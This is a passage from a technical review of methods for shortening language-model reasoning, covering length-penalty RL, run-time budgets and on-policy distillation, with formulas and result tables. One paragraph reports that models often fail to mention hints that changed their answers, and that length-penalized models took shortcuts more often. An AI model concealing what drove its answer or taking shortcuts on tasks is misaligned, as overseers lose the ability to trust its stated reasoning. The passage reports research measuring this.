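Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that much of the lost accuracy comes from the RL algorithm rather than the length limit. They trained R1's 7-billion-parameter student with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 16 attempts per problem. At first, on almost half the problems, none of the 16 attempts earned any reward, mostly because the attempts were too long. Later, all 16 were correct on about 40% of the problems, and these easy problems pushed the model towards shorter responses of about 2,000 tokens, well below the limit.

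Their recipe replaces both kinds of problem in each batch with new ones. It also scales rewards across the whole batch instead of within each problem, and loosens a restriction that had blocked updates to rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". With these changes, responses first became shorter and then grew again to use the available budget. They report that the student fully regained its original accuracy with responses more than 70% shorter. The baseline is again the student before RL, so the result doesn't show what the same recipe would have achieved with a looser limit.

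When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model with RL on a small dataset, its responses became 55% shorter but its accuracy dropped on some tasks. Merging selected weight changes from that training into the original model recovered the accuracy and kept responses 47% shorter.

### Penalties that depend on difficulty

A single limit gives a problem that needs 300 tokens the same allowance as one that needs 8,000. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, tie the penalty to how often the model solves each problem. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, write the reward as

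$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \beta\, L \cdot \max\!\left(\text{acc},\, \frac{1}{G}\right)$$

where acc is the share of the $G$ attempts that are correct and $\beta$ sets the strength. Take $\beta = 0.00005$ and eight attempts. If the model always solves the problem, the 2,000-token answer earns 0.90 and the 6,000-token answer 0.70. If it solves the problem once in eight attempts, an answer of the first length earns 0.99 and one of the second 0.96. The extra 4,000 tokens cost eight times as much on the easy problem.

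Xiang and colleagues cut DeepScaleR's average token use by half without a significant loss of accuracy. Their model used a larger share of its tokens on hard problems than a model trained with a uniform penalty, and it solved more of the hardest ones. A version of DLER tightens the token limit on problems that the student already solves reliably, which saved another 15% of tokens for R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student and 11% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

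This formula also penalizes wrong answers for length, so a short wrong answer gets more reward than a long one. Arora and Zanette avoid this by applying the length penalty only to correct answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites evidence that this restriction makes training more stable, though the reason is still an open question. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes other safeguards, such as limiting the bonus for short answers early in training so that length doesn't collapse.

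### Budgets at run time

A developer can also impose a budget without training. In *budget forcing*, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker when the model reaches a limit, and the model has to answer immediately. A simpler method stops the response at the limit and counts an unfinished response as wrong. Arora and Zanette tested this second method on R1's 7-billion-parameter student.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
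|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000-token limit | 92.0 (1,547) | 93.2 (4,086) | 56.3 (12,837) |
| 16,000-token limit | 91.9 (1,545) | 92.6 (3,818) | 54.3 (10,467) |
| 8,000-token limit | 92.0 (1,530) | 88.9 (3,316) | 39.0 (6,814) |
| RL, α = 0.2 | 87.2 (263) | 89.1 (2,121) | 52.3 (9,410) |

Averaged over all the benchmarks, the token limits compare badly with RL. On AIME alone, however, the 16,000-token limit reduced token use by 18% and accuracy by two points, which is about as good a tradeoff as the length penalty achieved. On GSM8K, the limits saved almost no tokens because the student's responses, though longer than necessary, rarely exceeded 8,000 tokens, and only training shortened them.

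Very long responses also inflate the baseline's average length. When Arora and Zanette lowered the limit from 32,000 to 24,000 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, its AIME accuracy stayed at 32.0% while its average response length fell by 951 tokens. The lower limit can save at most about 8,000 tokens per response, so at least 12% of responses ran past 24,000 tokens with no visible benefit. Some of these probably got stuck in loops. On hard benchmarks, part of the saving from any shortening method therefore comes from ending responses that would have failed anyway.

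A run-time budget doesn't change how the student reasons, so the student may still use most of a small budget on preliminaries. In an example from Hou and colleagues, a model with a budget of 2,000 thinking tokens used 453 of them to restate and interpret the problem, and ran out before it could find its mistake. After training with ThinkPrune, the model used 166 tokens on the same stage and solved the problem. L1 combines the two approaches by training the model to plan for a budget that the user sets at run time. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 points higher than DeepScaleR with budget forcing.

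The smallest length budget is no thinking. Qwen3 models have a setting that turns thinking off, and AutoL2S trains a student to choose between long and short reasoning with its first token. Skipping reasoning lowers scores much more on some questions than on others. When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to answer without reasoning, its score fell from 99.5% to 97.2% on GSM8K-Zero, from 81.4% to 28.3% on GSM8K, and from 78% to 44% on college mathematics.

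Telling a reasoning model to answer directly may not stop it from thinking. Given that instruction, OpenAI's o3-mini still used 602 tokens per college problem, about half its usual number, and its score fell from 97.3% to 96.0%.

Shorter output also doesn't prove that the model reasons more efficiently. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out that a prompt or trained setting may only make the model stop sooner. They therefore compare pairs of runs on the same GPQA Diamond question after equal amounts of reasoning.

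### Longer training and other subjects

Arora and Zanette's runs were too short to show whether a length penalty still lowers accuracy after more RL. Nohara and colleagues trained R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics for 480 steps, with several kinds of penalty at different strengths and with none. On all four mathematics benchmarks, the most accurate version wrote responses of medium length, and accuracy fell for the versions that wrote the most. A mild penalty can therefore make a student more accurate than the same amount of RL without a penalty, while a strong one still lowers accuracy.

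The effect of the length penalty varied between models. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 using about 6,600 tokens with the best difficulty-dependent penalty, compared with 19.5% using more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty. Qwen3-1.7B did at least as well without a penalty as in its best penalized run.

The researchers also recorded the most common answer among many attempts at each problem. This answer was correct more often as responses got longer, even where the accuracy of single attempts had stopped rising or begun to fall. Longer responses shifted the model's attempts towards the right answer overall but also made them vary more. A length penalty may therefore make majority votes less accurate even when it doesn't seem to reduce the accuracy of single attempts.

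There is less evidence outside mathematics. Nohara and colleagues found the same peak at medium length when they trained R1's student on programming. Arora and Zanette trained only on mathematics but also tested two other kinds of question. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, their 7-billion-parameter student with $\alpha = 0.2$ used 26% fewer tokens than the student given equal RL without a penalty, with no loss of accuracy. On logic puzzles, it used 41% fewer tokens and lost about two points of accuracy. The smaller student lost more accuracy on the puzzles, scoring 45.0% before RL, 39.0% after RL without a penalty and 31.4% with $\alpha = 0.2$, though these scores varied widely between runs.

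L1's accuracy on GPQA and on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, rose with the budget and matched its control at similar lengths, but its responses on these questions missed the requested length by 20% to 40%. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports that RL with a length penalty made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more accurate and efficient than ordinary RL did at judging whether stories had plot holes. The researchers expect such a penalty to be harder to balance in long-form writing.

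A length penalty may affect more than accuracy. Arora and Zanette added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and counted how often the 7-billion-parameter student mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. The rate fell from 62% before RL to 52% after RL with $\alpha = 0.2$. They give no figure for RL without the penalty, so the penalty may not be the cause. However, the blog post *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports that, on a similar test, models were more open about hints after training with a length penalty. It also reports that the models took shortcuts more often.

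## Letting the teacher correct the student's own answers

Length rewards in RL give a whole response one score, so training has to determine by trial and error which of the response's thousands of tokens were unnecessary. *On-policy distillation* gives the student a separate signal for every token. As in ordinary distillation, the signal comes from a teacher model, but the student generates the text.

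### One training step

1. The student receives a question and writes a response, mistakes included.
2. The teacher reads the question and the response. It writes nothing, but at each position it computes the probability it would have given to the token the student chose.
3. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.
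4. The updated student answers new questions, and the cycle repeats.

The signal for the token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities and $s_t$ is the question plus the response so far. If the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.39. Averaged over all the tokens the student might write next, the signal is the negative of the *reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

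$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_S(v \mid s_t)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v \mid s_t)}{\pi_T(v \mid s_t)}$$

The divergence weights each term by the student's probability, so it heavily penalizes tokens that the student often writes and the teacher rarely would. It penalizes the student less for leaving out something the teacher would write. SFT corresponds to the forward divergence, which swaps the two models in the formula.

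Suppose a model that has reached an answer either stops or writes "Wait" and rechecks it. If the student writes "Wait" half the time and the teacher 1% of the time, the reverse divergence is 1.61. If the student writes it 1% of the time and the teacher half the time, the reverse divergence is 0.64. These values are swapped for the forward divergence, which SFT minimizes, so SFT penalizes a missing recheck more than an unnecessary one.

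This is one reason to hope that on-policy distillation passes on less verbosity. The student also gets a signal on its own mistakes. But the divergence is zero only when the two models agree, so a teacher that rechecks everything still trains the student to do the same.

Alibaba used on-policy distillation to train the smaller Qwen3 models in 2025. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5 as later flagship models whose developers adopted the method, though most flagship models are far larger than the students discussed here. The Qwen3 models are verbose, as Zhang and colleagues' test on school arithmetic showed.

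In *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B as the teacher, and the student's responses became longer on all five benchmarks. To shorten the responses, a developer has to change either the teacher or the text the teacher scores.

### The same model, told to be concise

In *CRISP* (Sang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is a copy of the student with an extra instruction in its prompt to solve the problem concisely and avoid unnecessary steps. The student receives only the problem and writes a response, and training reduces the reverse divergence between the two models' predictions at each token. The student gradually learns to write as if it had received the instruction. The method needs no correct answers or length target.

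Every 50 training steps, the researchers replace the teacher with a fresh copy of the student. Each new teacher is more concise than the last because the student has already become briefer and the instruction shortens its responses further. The table shows percentage accuracy after 99 steps, averaged over eight attempts, with the change in length in brackets. The cautious instruction adds a requirement not to skip steps on difficult problems.

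| Model | Instruction | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 95.7 | 76.2 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Cautious | 95.7 (−32%) | 75.0 (−17%) | 65.8 (−18%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain | 95.7 (−57%) | 72.9 (−33%) | 58.8 (−28%) |
| Qwen3-14B | Untrained | 93.0 | 75.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Cautious | 95.2 (−35%) | 75.0 (−20%) | 67.1 (−17%) |
| Qwen3-14B | Plain | 96.3 (−56%) | 73.8 (−38%) | 62.9 (−32%) |
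| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Untrained | 71.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Cautious | 79.8 (−23%) | 42.1 (+3%) | 26.2 (0%) |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Plain | 82.1 (−32%) | 39.2 (−6%) | 27.1 (−7%) |

On MATH-500, the two Qwen3 models wrote 32% to 57% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. The savings were smaller on AIME, where the instruction presumably changes the teacher's predictions less because more of the steps are necessary. On AIME 2025, the hardest test, Qwen3-8B lost 11.6 points with the plain instruction and 4.6 with the cautious one, although the abstract describes accuracy as preserved. It also lost about three points on GPQA Diamond.

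The student distilled from R1 gave shorter and more accurate answers on MATH-500 after this training, but its starting score was suspiciously low. DeepSeek measured 89.1% for the same model, so some of the gain may reflect test conditions that lowered the starting score. Its answers also shortened less than Qwen3's. Arora and Zanette found that R1's students barely respond to requests for brevity, and a teacher that ignores such requests gives the student few concise answers to learn from.

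The results depended heavily on how often the researchers refreshed the teacher. A teacher they never refreshed saved only 18% of tokens on MATH-500. When they refreshed it after every step, training collapsed and accuracy fell to 60.8% on the same benchmark. When they used the forward divergence instead of the reverse one, accuracy fell to nearly zero within about 100 steps and responses grew to the token limit. Training for too long also hurt accuracy. Over a full pass through the data with the cautious instruction, Qwen3-8B's responses on MATH-500 shrank from about 4,800 tokens to 2,000, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped to about 57%.

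### Rewriting the student's own trace

In mixed-policy distillation, introduced by Yang, Wu and colleagues, the student writes a trace and the larger teacher rewrites it as a short summary that adds no new information. The summary keeps the student's solution path but uses the teacher's wording. The student then learns to match the teacher's token probabilities along the summary. This last step isn't strictly on-policy, because the student trains on text it didn't write.

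Yang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 200 steps, with eight problems per step. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with thousands of tokens per response in brackets. CodeMMLU tests knowledge of computer code.

| Method | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | CodeMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 94.5 (2.1) | 63.3 (16.8) | 53.3 (17.7) | 81.2 (3.6) |
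| Untrained, asked to be concise | 94.1 (1.2) | 70.0 (14.5) | 50.0 (15.2) | 82.0 (2.4) |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 94.0 (3.1) | 73.3 (20.9) | 53.3 (21.9) | 84.2 (5.2) |
| CRISP, with Qwen3-8B as teacher | 94.3 (1.7) | 70.0 (14.8) | 56.6 (16.3) | 82.7 (4.1) |
| Mixed-policy distillation | 94.2 (1.4) | 73.3 (13.4) | 56.7 (12.9) | 82.8 (2.3) |

Across five benchmarks, the fifth made up of questions about long documents, mixed-policy distillation reduced token use by an average of 25.6%, and the average score rose from 68.2% to 71.3%. Asking the untrained model to be concise achieved much of the same saving, reducing the average from 8,200 tokens to 6,900, compared with 6,100 for the trained model. Because the scoring is lenient, some loss of reliability on single attempts may not show up in it.

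The student's responses shrank far less than its training text. On a sample of 100 problems, the teacher's summaries were 93% shorter than the original traces, but the trained student wrote two thirds as much as before on GSM8K and about 80% as much on AIME 2024. The method also keeps summaries of wrong solutions because it doesn't check the answers.

### Answering from part of a trace

Silvestri and Cetin, whose student learns to match the answers of a frozen copy of itself from partial traces, train only the answer and leave the thinking alone. They cut each full trace $r$ at a random point, anywhere from the first token to the last, and give the student only the part before the cut, $\bar r$. The loss for a question $x$ is

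$$L = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_T(\text{answer} \mid x, r)\,\|\,p_S(\text{answer} \mid x, \bar r)\big)$$

The method uses the forward divergence on text from the frozen copy, so it is self-distillation but not strictly on-policy distillation. It mainly helps when a user stops the model early. With a limit of 128 thinking tokens, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 26.3% to 63.5%.

The student also wrote less when it was allowed up to 8,192 thinking tokens, although the loss covers no thinking tokens. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B trained separately on problems from each of four sources. Countdown problems require an equation that reaches a target number, and Dolci is a set of harder mathematics problems.

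| Problems | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before, correct responses | Tokens after, correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 93.6 | 783 | 247 |
| MATH-500 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 2,810 | 1,570 |
| Countdown | 84.9 | 81.3 | 1,209 | 660 |
| Dolci | 34.2 | 24.2 | 6,915 | 3,328 |

The saving barely lowered scores on GSM8K and MATH-500, but the model lost ten points on Dolci. Before training, it needed nearly 7,000 tokens for a typical correct answer on Dolci, so learning to answer from a random part of the trace probably taught it to commit to an answer too early. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which saved version of each model to report.

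### Sudden growth in length

Plain on-policy distillation lengthened Qwen3-1.7B's responses by roughly a quarter to a half on the four benchmarks in the earlier table. In other experiments, length grew uncontrollably. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (*Demystifying OPD*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math students with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using R1's 7-billion-parameter student and OpenThinker3-7B as teachers. At first, accuracy rose and few responses repeated themselves. Then, within about 30 steps, nearly all training responses began to hit the token limit. Between 30% and 60% of them ended in extreme repetition, and accuracy on MATH-500 dropped sharply.

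They propose that this happens because the method judges tokens one at a time. After a student has written the same sentence several times, another copy is easy to predict, and the teacher often gives it a higher probability than the student does. If the teacher gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.99 and the student gives it 0.90, the signal is +0.10, so training encourages the repetition. Training doesn't apply any later signal to the token that started the repetition. QwQ-32B showed a similar weakness when it got stuck in its student's loop.

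From the beginning, repeated tokens received a larger signal than other tokens, but at first they were too rare to matter. Each update made them a little more common, which gave them more weight in the next one. After the collapse they made up about 30% of all tokens, and their average signal was four to nine times that of the rest.

To stop this, the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the initial student and mixed in SFT on complete traces written by R1. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.9% to 36.1% for the smaller student and from 43.8% to 47.6% for the larger one. In a separate test with the smaller student, the penalty alone added 1.7 points and the complete traces another 6.0, so most of the improvement came from returning partly to SFT.

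### Two ways to end a response

A simpler reason the student sometimes loses the ability to stop is that it and the teacher use different special tokens to end a response. A base model, trained only to continue text, typically uses a token that marks the end of a document, while a model trained further for conversation often uses one that marks the end of its turn. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, found that this difference can make responses excessively long when the student is a base model and the teacher is not.

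Take a student that has just finished a correct answer. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of document | 0.80 | 0.04 | −3.00 |
| End of turn | almost 0 | 0.90 | almost never given |
| "Wait" | 0.20 | 0.06 | −1.20 |

The teacher would stop with probability 0.94 and the student with probability 0.80, so training should make the student more likely to stop. But on-policy distillation only scores tokens that the student writes, and the student almost never writes the end-of-turn token. The token it normally uses to stop gets a strongly negative signal because the teacher uses a different one. "Wait" also gets a negative signal, but a weaker one.

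The probabilities have to add up to 1, so a token becomes more likely if its signal is above the average, which is 0.8 × (−3.00) + 0.2 × (−1.20) = −2.64. The signal for "Wait" is −1.20, so "Wait" becomes more likely. The updates continue until the student's probabilities for the two tokens have the same ratio as the teacher's, 0.04 to 0.06. The student then stops 40% of the time where the teacher stops 94% of the time.

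In the real experiment, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-4B as the teacher, the student assigned the teacher's end token a probability of about one in a hundred billion. The probability the student assigned to its own end token fell from about 0.8 to almost zero during training. Many responses contained the correct answer early, then repeated text until they reached the length limit.

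Yang, Yu and colleagues compared four fixes:

- The software accepts either token as the end of a response. This changed almost nothing, because the student still hardly ever wrote the second token and training still suppressed the first.
- The teacher's probabilities for all end tokens go to the one that the student uses.
- Both models' end tokens count as a single action, "stop", with their probabilities added together.
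- The student may use only one end token, and the teacher's probabilities move to that token as well.

The last three all prevented the collapse in Qwen3. With a single "stop" action, the signal in the invented example becomes log(0.94/0.80) = +0.16, so training makes stopping more likely. This version also greatly shortened responses in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, although the Llama student still wrote much more than its teacher. The configuration files of the two Gemma models list the same end tokens, but the models use different ones in practice, so comparing the files isn't enough to find the problem.

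### Growth that remains

The mismatch can't explain every case. The same researchers trained an early version of K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model, with the finished model as its teacher. Even with the "stop" correction, nearly all responses eventually ran to the limit. Versions from later in development already used the teacher's end token and did not have this problem, with or without the correction.

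He, Lei and colleagues ran into this problem with a teacher that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens about olympiad proofs. One failed response gives the correct answer to an AIME problem and then repeats the same self-check 972 times. When they ignored the teacher's signal on the tokens that end the thinking and the response, response length grew more slowly at first, but the share of truncated responses still rose sharply late in training. Penalizing the student for drifting from its initial version kept this share near zero. With both measures, Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 rose from 71.3% to 90.8%. Testing allowed up to 160,000 tokens per response, so this result shows that training was stable but doesn't show that the model needs less compute to run.

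Two studies from October 2026 suggest that the teacher's judgment of the student's text is often at fault. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and a limit of about 8,000 tokens. After training, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the limit. The teacher's responses averaged 3,090 tokens and only 2.1% hit the limit, so the student can't have copied the length from the teacher.

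Before training began, the researchers had the teacher score a set of the student's responses, and it already gave overlong, repetitive ones higher scores. Yang, Yu and colleagues found the end-token mismatch in almost the same pair of models, so it probably explains part of the collapse. Leaving out training responses that hit the limit reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by 3.1 points. Fine-tuning the student on complete traces beforehand also helped.

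Cui and colleagues also report a successful case, in which R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student learned from JustRL-1.5B, the same student after further RL. The student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, while its average response shrank from 11,190 tokens to 9,720. This teacher gave higher scores to responses that were correct and short.

The other October study used a student and a teacher that had both already been trained for conversation. Chen, Yao and Kong (2026), in *How Much Do Teacher Bridges Matter in Interleaved On-Policy Distillation?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher on fixed sets of responses, some of which included a paragraph by the teacher. After four updates, accuracy on 512 mathematics questions was about four points higher than at the start, and about 41 responses reached the 4,096-token limit. After eight updates,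 184 responses reached the limit and the accuracy gain had disappeared. In an earlier run that collapsed in the same way, most of the unfinished responses were endless self-corrections rather than exact repetition.

Even the four-update models may have been less stable than they looked, because the researchers tested them in a 16-bit number format that rounds away most small changes to a model's parameters. At full precision, the models they checked often kept generating until they reached the length limit. The researchers also tried four fixes and a teacher with responses of similar length in longer training on fresh responses, but no version both stopped reliably and became more accurate.

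### A teacher that averages 247 tokens

Training for conversation doesn't typically cause a collapse. In *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four small Qwen3 students with several teachers. On-policy methods kept response length fairly steady in every pairing, while SFT on the same teachers' text sometimes changed it greatly.

The clearest case is GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that returns its final response without its thinking. Its responses averaged 247 tokens, and SFT on 2,400 of them made all four students write less and less during training. The table gives each student's average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a 2025 competition run by Harvard and MIT students, using the version of the student that did best on separate problems.

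| Student | Untrained | SFT | Rubric | Bridged self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.2 | 57.2 | 59.7 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 44.4 | 39.7 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.8 | 36.9 | 36.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10.8 | 2.8 | 11.4 | 12.5 |

SFT lowered the accuracy of three of the four students, and by the end of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved almost nothing. The short responses are probably not the only reason, because SFT on traces of about 4,000 tokens from Qwen3-32B also lowered three of the four scores, though by less for the smallest student.

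Neither of the on-policy methods in the table uses GPT-5.6 Luna's token probabilities, which OpenAI doesn't provide. In the rubric method, the teacher writes grading criteria for each question and scores the student's responses against them. In bridged self-distillation, a program first checks whether the student's answer is right. If it is wrong, a copy of the student that has read the teacher's response scores each token. A token gets a larger penalty if reading that response makes the copy less likely to produce it. The student doesn't have to imitate the 247-token text, so it keeps its own way of reasoning and its usual response length.

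Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried a version without the answer check, in which the copy's token probabilities guide training on every response. When Qwen3-32B supplied the solutions, Qwen3-4B's responses shrank from 16,800 tokens to 12,500. Its accuracy fell from 63.3% after 25 steps to 55.8% after 150.
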